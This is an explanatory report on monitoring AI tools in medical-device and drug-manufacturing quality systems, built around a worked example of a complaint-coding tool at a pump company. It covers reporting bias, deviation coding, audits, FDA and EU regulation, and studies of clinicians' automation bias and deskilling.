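People make coding mistakes too. As in the monthly audit, two people should independently code some of the same complaints, and the company should recode some old ones whenever it changes a definition. When two members of Ren's team independently coded the safety notices, their kappa was 0.80, which is good agreement. Someone should also read a random sample of the complaints coded as unrelated to the tool.

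### How publicity or a new button creates a false trend

People report more when something reminds them to. *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension*, a 2026 study of a treatment for high blood pressure, lists "stimulated reporting" among the weaknesses of the FDA's database. These are reports that people might not have made without a news story, a lawsuit or a safety warning. A new form or a reporting button that is easier to use can also increase reporting.

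The next table applies the formula from the start of this section to the pump company. In every row, reviewers catch 80% of the wrong codes.

| What changes | Wrong codes | Errors caught | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 210 | 168 | 10% | 17 |
| Company adds a "report a problem" button | 210 | 168 | 30% | 50 |
| Tool's error rate doubles | 420 | 336 | 10% | 34 |
| Error rate doubles and reviewers tire of reporting | 420 | 336 | 5% | 17 |

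For an average of 17 reports a month, the upper control limit is about 29. The chart would signal both when the tool got worse and when the company added the button, and the button would cause the larger rise. It would not signal in the last row, where reviewers may have stopped reporting because nobody replied.

Ratings can be even more confusing. In the earlier example, users rated 5% of the answers they disliked and 1.2% of the others. Suppose the software starts reminding them to rate answers, and they now rate 10% of both groups. Out of 10,000 answers, negative ratings double from 50 to 100, but their share of all ratings falls from 32% to 10%. Managers could conclude from these figures that the tool had become worse or better, even though it had not changed.

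Some recent appeals for reports will probably increase the number that mention AI, even if AI causes no more harm than before. The Patient Safety Authority has asked Pennsylvania's hospitals to write "AI" and the name of the software in their reports, and ECRI's new pathway will bring in reports that nobody would have sent it previously. Both appeals are sensible, since more reports mean more chances to find a fault, but a rise that follows them is weak evidence that the tools are getting worse.

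The simplest precaution is to mark every new form, training session and news story on the chart, and to start a new baseline after any lasting change in how people report. The company can also introduce a reporting button at only some of its desks. If reports triple in Leeds, which has the button, and stay level at a desk with the same version of the tool but no button, the button is the likely cause.

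The dates of the errors can also help. After a news story in June, people may report errors from March. When the company plots reports by month received, they rise in June. Plotting them by the month of the error instead moves some of the extra reports to before the story appeared, which suggests that people are reporting more of what was already happening.

Reviewers probably report most serious errors even without a convenient button, so adding one should mainly increase reports of minor errors. If reports of serious errors also rise, the company should suspect a problem with the tool. It can then check the monthly blind audit, which does not depend on anyone's willingness to report.

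## Deviations, audit findings and what regulators require

Complaints about an AI tool are voluntary, but staff must record any deviation they see, and auditors must record their findings. Someone must also investigate or answer each of these records, so they usually contain more detail than complaints. However, both depend on rules written beforehand, so an AI error that breaks no procedure or requirement will produce neither a deviation nor a finding.

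### When an AI error becomes a deviation

A wrong output is not in itself a deviation. A reviewer at the pump company who changes "display" to "battery" is following the procedure. If the company treated all 271 overrides in an ordinary month as deviations, investigators would have no time for the serious ones. The table shows how the company might treat several events.

| Event | What it departs from | Likely class |
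|---|---|---|
| Reviewer corrects a wrong code | Nothing | Not a deviation |
| Reviewer accepts forty codes without opening the complaints | Review procedure | Minor, or major if rereading finds serious errors |
| Monthly audit puts the error rate above the approved limit | Tool's specification | Major |
| Supplier updates the model without the company's approval | Change procedure | Major |
| Missed flag makes an injury report late | Reporting procedure and the law | Critical |

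An error rate can breach a specification only if the company has approved a limit. Suppose the company sets the limit at 3% and opens a deviation whenever more than 12 of the 400 codes audited each month are wrong. If the true rate stays at 2%, the chance of 13 or more errors is about 6% a month, so the company would investigate a sound tool about once every 16 months. Using the control chart's limit of 17 errors instead would avoid most of these investigations, but the company would take longer to detect a real decline.

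A deviation's class reflects the harm it could cause and determines how thorough the investigation is. For example, the tool failed to flag the hospital's report of a silent alarm. US rules generally give a manufacturer 30 calendar days to report a serious injury that its device may have caused, so by the time the hospital calls again, the company may be late. The investigator first has the safety specialist assess the case and send any overdue report, then retrieves the tool's version, the text it received, its output and the reviewer's actions, and searches for similar complaints that the same fault may have affected.

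If the problem is small and contained, the company corrects the file and closes the deviation. A missed injury, or a third deviation with the same cause, would justify a CAPA. The company can recognise the third deviation as a repeat only if investigators recorded the cause of the first two consistently.

### How "human error" can hide a faulty tool

Investigators usually choose the cause from a list of codes, and "human error" is a common entry. It fits almost any fault in an AI tool with a human reviewer, because the reviewer could have stopped every error that reached the files.

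In an ordinary month, the pump company's reviewers accept 42 wrong codes. Suppose about 4 of these are later discovered and become deviations. The tool's error rate then doubles. Reviewers still catch 80% of its errors, but they now accept 84 wrong codes, and deviations rise to about 8. If investigators classify all 8 as "human error: reviewer did not detect wrong code", the trend will make it look as if reviewers have become careless.

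The company retrains the reviewers, and they begin to catch 90% of errors. Accepted errors fall back to 42 and deviations to 4, and the company closes the CAPA as effective. The tool is still making twice as many errors as before, and the number accepted will rise again as soon as the reviewers become less careful.

Under Chapter 1 of the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), the standards for making medicines, a drug maker that blames human error should justify that conclusion. It should also take care not to overlook faults in the process, procedure or system.

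### Codes that separate the tool from its users

A better form asks two questions: where did the error begin, and why did nobody stop it? The same five codes can answer both.

| Code | Meaning | Example at the pump company | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The tool mishandled a complete input within its intended use | No flag for "needed some extra attention afterwards" | The same version still gives no flag when it receives the full text again |
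| Data | The input was incomplete, altered or outside the intended use | Web form cut the complaint off after 200 characters | The logged input differs from the customer's text |
| Interface | The screen hid information or made a mistake easy | One button accepts a whole page of codes | Several reviewers make the same slip |
| Procedure | The instructions were wrong or left something out | Instructions cover the code but not the flag | The reviewer followed the instructions |
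| User | A trained person departed from a workable procedure | Reviewer signed without opening the text | The access log, and colleagues with the same workload who did open it |

The silent-alarm case began with the model, and nobody caught the problem because the procedure did not require the reviewer to check the flag. A form with only one cause field might have recorded "human error", although the reviewer did nothing wrong.

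An investigator should choose "user" as the cause only when there is evidence for it, not because no other cause turned up. Without that evidence, "not established" is more accurate, and a rise in that code shows that the logs need improving. The company should also recode last year's "human error" deviations under the new scheme. Otherwise every new category will start from zero and appear to rise.

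Even with good codes, trends take longer to detect when there are few deviations. Eight deviations a month spread over five codes leaves one or two per code, so quarterly or yearly comparisons make more sense than a monthly chart.

### A fault that appeared only when sorted by site

Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, describes one such case in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A European drug maker had built an AI tool that read deviation descriptions, proposed a risk class for each and drafted CAPA content. The quality team approved every classification, and each one looked reasonable.

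During a periodic review, Bhandari and the client sorted several months of classifications by site. At one site, the tool had rated every deviation medium or low risk. It had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The tool gave lower ratings to deviations that lacked words associated with serious problems, such as "sterile". Some of them should have been rated high risk.

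This is one consultant's account, without numbers, but a simple calculation shows how soon such a pattern could stand out. If a fifth of all deviations are normally high risk, the chance of seeing none in 14 consecutive deviations is about 4%. If a tenth are high risk, a run of 29 without one is about as unlikely. A packaging site may actually have fewer serious deviations, so someone still has to reread a sample of the records.

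Under the codes above, the error began with the data, because the tool was working outside the conditions it had learned from. The procedure did not prevent the error because it did not require an assessment at each new site. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before a new site uses the tool. Retraining the approvers would probably have achieved little, because they could not have seen the pattern from a single classification.

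### What auditors examine

An auditor compares what a company does with what it is supposed to do. For an AI tool, a practical method is to pick a few finished cases and trace each one through the records.

The tool's log should show the input, output, time and version. The auditor can check that the company tested and approved that version, and that every change in the version history has a matching approval. An unapproved version in the log is an audit finding even if it works perfectly.

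Review records show who accepted or changed each output and when, and the times are especially useful. If a reviewer accepted 240 codes in an hour, they spent an average of 15 seconds on each, too little to read most complaints. An auditor can then conclude that the review was not working as the procedure assumes, even without finding a wrong code.

Access records show who could change the model, its settings or the log. An auditor may find that a former employee still has an account, or that the people who report the error rate can also edit the data behind it. Europe's draft rules for AI in drug manufacturing, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, would require companies to restrict access to test data as well, log any changes to it, and record when and how many times they used it for testing.

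An auditor should also look at the trends, because a control chart is useless if nobody responds to its signals. If a chart signalled in March, the files should show who investigated and what they concluded.

All of this is harder when an outside supplier runs the AI. *Good manufacturing practice*, a European Medicines Agency page about a 2026 workshop, lists a question for experts about how companies can preserve independent audits and see changes when AI runs in a supplier's cloud. If the contract gives the pump company no right to the version history, its auditor can only record that the history is missing.

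### Why audit findings make a poor chart

Most companies audit a given process only once or twice a year, and an audit may produce a few findings. Suppose the pump company's tool usually receives three findings a year. On a control chart for counts, the upper limit would be about 8.2, so the chart would signal at nine. If the underlying problems doubled, raising the average to six findings a year, the chance of nine or more in a given year would be about 15%, and the chart would take more than six years on average to signal.

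The number of audit findings also depends heavily on the audit plan. One year, an auditor may spend an hour on the tool during a general audit. The next year, another may spend two days on it with a data scientist. If findings rise from one to seven, the extra attention is the most likely reason. Dividing findings by audit hours helps only a little, because auditors differ in skill and look first where they expect trouble.

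Findings also vary in size. "Reviewers were not trained on the June update" is one finding, whether the missed training affected 4 codes or 4,000. Another auditor might write a separate finding for each of three desks for the same problem.

Regulators' inspection statistics have similar limits. *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, an article in the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's trade publication, lists risk management, purchasing and complaint handling among the top observations from inspections under the new US device rule. These may be the most common faults, or the subjects inspectors check most often.

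The new rule may affect the number of findings because, unlike the old one, it does not shield internal audit reports from routine FDA inspection. Auditors who know an inspector may read their reports could write fewer findings or use milder words, so a fall in findings after February 2026 would be weak evidence of improvement.

An audit can still produce a usable rate if it includes a fixed test. For example, the auditor could draw 60 random complaints at each audit and check whether each record contains the tool's version, original output and final decision. If all 60 do, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 5% for the share of incomplete records. A repeated finding is useful even without statistics, because it means the last CAPA failed.

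### The FDA's warning letter on AI in drug manufacturing

In April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to a small drug maker in Livonia, Michigan, partly because of how the company had used AI to run its quality system. Earlier AI-related letters had concerned whether an AI product was itself a medical device, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026).

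The FDA's letter *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) follows an inspection in October 2025. The company told inspectors that it had used AI agents to help comply with FDA rules. The AI had written drug specifications, procedures and master production records, which set out how to make each product. The company had not reviewed these documents for accuracy and compliance, which the FDA treated as a violation.

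The company had also distributed drugs without process validation, which shows that a manufacturing process can reliably make a product to specification. When inspectors pointed this out, the company said it had not known about the requirement because its AI agent "never told" it.

AI was only one of many problems at the factory, and the letter gives no reason to think that a better AI model would have fixed the others. Inspectors found insects and filth in the building. The company had released products without testing them for microbes and had not properly tested its ingredients. It was also selling unapproved products for shingles and genital herpes.

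The company had already stopped production. The FDA asked it to list the discontinued drugs, explain how it would verify those still on sale, and give notice before resuming production. If it resumes and uses AI for this work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear any AI output or recommendation. The FDA also advised it to hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation and check that the corrective actions worked.

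*FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes an attorney who said the FDA's letter does not mean that the agency opposes AI. That seems right, since the letter allows the company to use AI again if people check the results.

The letter does not mention drift or trending, but it shows a limit of human review. Carefully reading every document the AI had written would not have revealed that it never wrote a validation plan. This is a missed signal, and the remedy is similar to rereading unflagged complaints. The quality unit has to go through the regulations and check that each requirement has a document, as well as checking the documents that exist.

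### Draft Annex 22 and its reconsideration

The European Commission and PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectorates, consulted on a draft of Annex 22 from July to October 2025. The draft covers AI models in critical manufacturing tasks, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data reliability. It allows only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input, which excludes large language models from critical tasks.

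Several clauses of the PIC/S draft concern monitoring:

- Companies should document any change to the model, the system or the process around it, and decide whether to retest the model. They must justify a decision not to retest (10.1).
- They should use effective measures to detect unauthorised changes (10.2).
- They should regularly monitor the model's performance, using the measures defined for it (10.3).
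- They should regularly check that inputs remain within the intended use, and define measures of drift in the inputs (10.4).
- If they tested a model less because a person makes the final decision, they should keep records of that person's work (10.5) and monitor the person's training and consistency as they would for any manual process (3.3).

Charting only the inputs or the number of flags would not be enough to meet the requirement to monitor performance. The draft's examples of performance measures include sensitivity, the share of true cases that the model finds, and a company can't calculate sensitivity without reference answers.

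In the draft, "regularly" could mean weekly or yearly. The draft requires enough test data for adequate statistical confidence but sets no such condition for monitoring after release. It does not require control charts or alarm limits, or mention overrides or complaints. A company could check ten outputs a year and argue that it had complied, although it would detect almost nothing with such a small sample.

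The clauses on human review fill part of this gap. According to Bhandari, they let a company test the model less if it can show that its reviewers perform consistently. Bhandari considers this harder than testing the model, because most teams have much more practice at testing software. This requirement would also give inspectors a reason to ask for override and review records.

The draft attracted about 1,300 comments, and in February 2026 the European Medicines Agency expected to publish the final text by the end of the year (EMA, 2026). The main dispute was over the ban on certain models. ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers, asked regulators to set expectations for models that learn during use or give variable outputs, instead of excluding them. GMP Publishing reports that many others also wanted risk-based rules.

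The agency then reopened the question at a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. It asked experts how safeguards around generative AI could stay effective when the model drifts or changes, and whether some decisions are too critical for any safeguards to be enough. The answer will affect how companies monitor these tools. A model with variable outputs may flag 195 of 200 known cases one day and 192 the next with no change in the software, so a company would need several runs to separate drift from ordinary variation.

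EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, put the annex's publication in early 2027. The annex was still a draft in early November 2026, so its wording may change.

Until then, as European Pharmaceutical Review notes, AI in drug factories falls under Annex 11, the guideline on computerised systems, last substantively updated in 2011. The guideline already calls for companies to assess all incidents, find the root cause of critical ones, and periodically evaluate each system, including its deviations, problems and upgrades. Inspectors can therefore already ask a drug maker to trend these records for its AI tool.

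### The US device rule and ISO 13485

Since 2 February 2026, the US quality rule for medical devices has incorporated ISO 13485:2016, the international standard for device makers' quality systems. The standard does not mention AI, but several of its clauses apply to an AI tool.

Clause 4.1.6 requires a company to validate software used in its quality system before first use and, as appropriate, after changes, with effort proportionate to the risk. Clause 8.2 covers customer feedback, complaints, internal audits and process monitoring. Clause 8.4 comes closest to requiring trending. Under it, the company must collect and analyse data on feedback, audits, suppliers, and process and product trends, and must decide which statistical methods to use. Clause 8.5 covers improvement, including CAPA.

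Article 88 of the EU's device regulation is more explicit about trends. It requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in non-serious incidents if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk. They must state in advance how they will identify such an increase.

An AI tool that sorts complaints can distort the trend analysis that these rules require. Suppose customers send 1,000 battery complaints a month, the tool miscodes 20% of them, and reviewers don't notice. The company counts 800. Battery faults then rise by a quarter, to 1,250 complaints, while the tool drifts and miscodes 40%. The company now counts 750, so its chart shows a small improvement even though the batteries have become considerably worse.

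### Drug safety and the EU AI Act

The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), a non-governmental body, published *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* in December 2025. The report gives non-binding advice on using AI in pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harmful effects. One such use, sorting serious reports from others, closely resembles the pump company's flags. The report sets out principles such as human oversight, validity and control in proportion to risk, and treats performance checks as work that continues after release.

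It may still influence the rules. The European Medicines Agency has called it "an important foundation for future regulatory guidance". The agency plans to consult on its own guidance for AI in drug safety in the second quarter of 2027. In an early survey, regulators and companies named human oversight as the most critical topic.

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and incidents, apply only to AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 72 requires the provider, usually the developer, to run a documented monitoring system under a written plan. The provider must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime, so a provider that only waits for complaints would not comply. The article sets no sample size or frequency.

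Article 73 covers serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health. The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that the AI system caused or probably caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a widespread breach of the law or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A company will struggle to meet these deadlines if it needs a month to find out which version of the system was running.

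Medical devices already have a reporting system, so Article 73 of the AI Act requires their makers to report only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. For other duties, the AI Act and the device regulations apply together, according to guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025).

A 2026 amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. IntuitionLabs reports that they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* confirms that Annex I includes both EU device regulations, so the later date applies to AI in medical devices.

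These texts cover different organisations, and most would not apply to the pump company's complaint tool.

| Text | Position in early December 2026 | Does it cover the complaint tool? |
|---|---|---|
| EU GMP Annex 11 | In use, last substantively updated in 2011 | No, it covers medicines |
| Draft EU GMP Annex 22 | Publication planned for early 2027 | No, it covers medicines |
| US device quality rule, with ISO 13485 | In force since February 2026 | Yes, as software in the quality system |
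| CIOMS report | Published, not binding | No, but the tasks are similar |
| EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Probably not, as the tool is neither a device nor a listed high-risk use |

### The dispute over continuous monitoring

In 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use. It stressed that the request was neither guidance nor a proposal for new rules. It argued for monitoring on the grounds that developers mostly test these devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict how a device will behave as hospitals, patients and users change. It asked what should trigger a closer evaluation, what data hospitals and companies use, and how they balance automated checks with expert review.

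The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), which represents more than 5,500 specialists in health data, made the fullest case for continuous monitoring. AMIA (2025) argued that checks for drift should be standard practice, with separate results for different patient groups. It also wanted version control, audit trails and predefined triggers for revalidation or corrective action, and it supported sharing results between institutions.

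Hospitals agreed that AI devices need monitoring but did not want to be responsible for it. The American Hospital Association (2025), which has nearly 5,000 member organisations, argued that vendors must be accountable for the tools they sell. Hospitals often can't examine a model's inner workings to find its flaws, and small rural hospitals may lack the staff to monitor it. The association warned that this shortage already keeps many of them from using AI. MedTech Dive found the same position among other medical groups.

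The concern about how much time audits take is reasonable. If a radiologist needs five minutes to check a case, auditing 400 cases a month for one algorithm takes 33 hours. A hospital with 17 algorithms, as many as the Mayo Clinic monitors, would need about 570 hours a month, the work of three or four full-time radiologists. The association's answer is to concentrate on the tools that could do the most harm.

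Vendors working alone can miss a problem at a single hospital. Suppose 20 hospitals each have a 2% error rate, and a new scanner raises the rate at one of them to 12%. A vendor that pools equal samples from all 20 will see the overall rate rise only to 2.5%. To detect the problem, the vendor would have to examine each hospital separately, and it would still need the hospital to supply cases and reference answers and to report the new scanner. Hospitals and vendors could divide the work, with hospitals sending a small random sample of cases and reporting local changes, and the vendor doing the analysis and reporting the results back.

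According to RAPS, the trade groups AdvaMed and MDMA and the manufacturer Olympus opposed a separate system for AI, arguing that existing quality systems are enough. MDMA pointed to the clauses of ISO 13485 on feedback, complaints, faulty products and improvement. These clauses give the FDA a basis for demanding action, but feedback and complaints depend on someone noticing a problem, and users seldom notice a missed signal. Existing quality systems are therefore enough only if manufacturers also look for errors that nobody has reported.

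The hospital association also asked the FDA to add fields to its reports for unstable algorithms and for differences between a tool's training data and the patients it is used on. Vendors would have to fill in much of this, because a nurse who reports an incident can't know what data a tool was trained on.

Its least convincing request was to exempt decision-support tools from monitoring standards when a clinician independently reviews their advice. The association noted that US law does not treat certain of these tools as medical devices, and that hospitals sometimes build one to use for only a few months. But a clinician can't review a warning that never appears, and staff in the Oregon study had not noticed when alerts stopped. If the FDA has no authority over such tools, hospitals have more reason to monitor them themselves.

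## Over-reliance and misuse: what experiments say about a falling override rate

A fall in the pump company's override rate from 2.6% to 1.8% can mean that the tool has improved or that reviewers have become less careful, and the log alone isn't enough to tell which. In an experiment, researchers know which outputs are wrong, often because they introduced the errors deliberately, so they can measure how often people accept wrong outputs.

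### Radiologists and a pretend AI tool

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms with help from a supposed AI system, whose suggestions the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

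Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but they still graded most mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong.

A missing warning can mislead people too. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of 10 British breast-screening readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 39%, compared with 71% without AI. The readers also looked at those images less closely. Similarly, a reviewer at the pump company may take the absence of a flag on a complaint as a sign that nothing serious happened.

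Both experiments used far more errors than a hospital would tolerate. The pretend system was wrong in 30% of its main test. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the eye-tracking test had 14 missed findings and 14 false alarms among 60 mammograms. In both experiments, no patient's care depended on the answers. The results show that experts are susceptible to bad advice, but not how often a hospital's own readers will follow it.

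### Doctors given faulty advice from a language model

Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Their randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into the advice on three of the six cases.

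The physicians given sound advice on all six cases scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given faulty advice on three of the six scored 73.3%. Their leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases respectively, an average gap of 14.4 percentage points across all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both had sound advice, the gap on the other three was about 29 points.

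The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from good advice helping participants, not only from bad advice harming them. Sánchez adds that every participant had received the training, so the trial can't show whether training reduces over-reliance. It does show that a company can't assume a course will protect its reviewers from over-reliance.

Changing what people see on the screen may help more. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a similar trial with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on standard tests and a red, amber or green rating for each answer, based on the judgments of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because a redesigned screen can change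 how many errors reviewers catch, the pump company should mark any redesign on its override chart.

### Errors that the tool made by itself

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied errors that arose naturally. The researchers gave 46 physicians 16 skin-disease questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI tool's answer and the sources it cited, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. The invitation did not tell them that some of the tool's answers were wrong.

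Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, so the tool helped overall. After seeing its advice, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The next table covers the cases where only the tool or only the physician was right at first.

| | A citation seemed to support the tool | No citation did |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right: physician adopted its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
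| Tool wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

In these disagreements, physicians deferred to the tool about 75% of the time when a citation seemed to support its answer and 25% when none did. That was partly sensible, because the tool was right more often when its citations were convincing. But convincing citations also led physicians to abandon a right answer in 15 of 23 cases. If a company added citations to its tool and overrides fell, it could not tell from the log how much of the drop came from users correcting their own errors and how much from users abandoning right answers.

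The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions. Because the physicians themselves judged the citations, something else about those questions may have made the citations look convincing and also made the physicians less sure of their own answers.

A larger study shows why accepting a wrong output is not always over-reliance. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%), close to the error rate of the pump company's tool. The pathologists reached the right diagnosis in only 26 of those 120 readings and gave the same wrong answer as the AI in 93.

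In 81 of the 93 readings, the pathologist had also been wrong without AI, so most of the accepted errors in the lung study came from samples that were difficult for people as well. A hospital that had no readings made without AI might conclude instead that its pathologists had stopped checking. In the other 12 of the 93, the pathologist had been right alone and wrong with AI. The pathologists can have been right alone in at most 39 of the 120 readings, so they gave up a right answer in at least 31% of the readings where they had one. That is similar to the 35% (17 of 48) in Chanda and colleagues' study, and both results show over-reliance.

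### What a test lasting an hour leaves out

Six written cases can't show whether, over months, people come to trust a tool too much, tire of its alerts or learn when to doubt it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use.

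They define the immediate effect as the change in results when someone uses a tool for the first time. The habituation effect is the difference in results between using it for the first time today and having used it all along. The two effects together make up the tool's total effect.

Suppose the pump company's reviewers would leave 300 wrong codes a month in the files without the tool. In their first month with it, they leave 145, because they accept 42 of the tool's errors and replace 103 right codes with wrong ones. A year later, they catch 40% of the tool's errors instead of 80%, and leave 229. The immediate effect is 155 fewer wrong codes a month, the habituation effect is 84 more, and the total effect is 71 fewer. The tool is still worth having, but a short trial would have shown more than double the benefit that remained after a year.

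Taking part in a study also changes how people behave. Doctors may check more carefully than usual because they know researchers will score their answers, or less carefully because they know no patient is involved. Since these effects work in opposite directions, a company can't simply adjust the published figures up or down.

Evidence from real clinics is scarcer and sometimes more reassuring. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classifier did barely better than chance at distinguishing notes by doctors who had the chatbot from notes by doctors who did not. However, this does not show what the doctors would have done with a wrong assessment.

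### Whether people lose skill

Wang and Baiocchi also define a skilling effect, the difference in results between people who have just lost a tool after using it and people who never had it. If reviewers can no longer code complaints themselves, they will struggle to recognise a wrong code, and overrides will fall.

The evidence that attracted the most attention came from a 2025 Polish study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, summarised in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025). Four centres had introduced an AI tool that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The researchers compared only examinations done without the tool, before and after its introduction. In the three months before, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they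 found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients.

This was an observational study, so something other than the tool may have caused the drop. Zhou points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and that the patients differed between the two periods. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience would lose a skill in three months. They may have changed their habits instead.

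Later results are more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they used the tool and 27.2% after they stopped using it. The odds of finding one were 0.93 times as high afterwards (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This interval is consistent with a small loss of skill, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. The comparison is rough, because only the Polish estimate was adjusted for differences between patients and the two studies counted different kinds of growth. The result for the seven inexperienced doctors is less certain, because three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the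 last phase.

An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues that also found no decline in unaided examinations. The study took place at a single centre, and its team included developers of the tool. On balance, the evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weak. A company can easily check its own reviewers by having them code some complaints without the tool.

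### Planting wrong outputs

The pump company can run a small version of these experiments every month. A specialist codes 50 new complaints before they reach the reviewers, and the software then shows each reviewer a wrong code. The software puts the specialist's code in the file whatever the reviewer does. This tests whether reviewers catch the software's errors. The company already tests the software itself by running known reportable complaints through it.

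If reviewers normally catch 80% of planted errors, the company expects them to catch 40 of 50 each month. The lower control limit is 63%, so the chart signals at 31 or fewer catches. A fall to 40% would almost certainly trigger a signal in the first month. A fall to 65% would have about a 38% chance of triggering one each month, so it would take 2.6 months on average to detect.

This largely shows why the override rate has fallen. Suppose overrides fall to 1.8%. If reviewers still catch about 40 of the 50 planted errors, the tool has probably improved, but if they catch only 20, they have probably become less careful.

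The test works only if the planted errors resemble the tool's real ones. The company should copy mistakes that the blind audit found. Mistakes that reviewers overrode would make the test too easy, because someone has already caught them.

The catch rate may also be low because the cases are hard for anyone, as the lung study illustrates. To check, the company can give reviewers another 50 complaints of the same kinds with no code on the screen.

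| Right codes out of 50, wrong code shown | Right codes out of 50, no code shown | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 44 | Reviewers read most complaints |
| 20 | 44 | Reviewers rely too much on the tool |
| 20 | 22 | The complaints are hard or the coding rules are unclear |

The results with no code shown also show any loss of skill. Sánchez proposes similar audits of unaided work for hospitals, but notes that nobody yet knows how often to run them or how large a change they could detect.

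The company should keep planted errors rare, because reviewers who meet a mistake in every fifth complaint will look harder than usual. It should never plant one in a complaint that mentions a possible injury. It should exclude overrides of planted errors when calculating the override rate, since 40 extra overrides would raise it from 2.6% to about 3.0%. A hospital can't safely show a doctor a wrong result for a patient who is waiting for treatment, so it would have to use stored cases.

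### Review time

Most software already logs when a reviewer opens a complaint and when they accept the code. A drop in the median time between the two from 40 seconds to 20 may mean that reviewers have stopped reading. It may also mean that they know the work better, that a new screen saves clicks, or that complaints have become shorter, perhaps because a faulty web form is cutting them off.

The content of a case also affects review time. In Taib and colleagues' experiment, readers spent 34 seconds on a mammogram with four or more AI prompts and 25 seconds on one with none, according to AuntMinnie. A tool that raises fewer false alarms would therefore shorten reviews.

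A more useful measure is the share of codes that reviewers accept faster than anyone could read the complaint. At 250 words a minute, a 150-word complaint takes 36 seconds to read, so a reviewer who accepts its code after five seconds has not read all of it. The reviewer may still have a good reason, such as a batch of identical letters from one hospital.

A review may be slow because the reviewer was interrupted, not because they were careful. Hurrying does not always lead people to accept more errors. In the pathology experiment *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample. Wrong AI advice made them abandon a correct judgment in about 7% of assessments, with or without time pressure, but their estimates in these cases were less accurate under time pressure.

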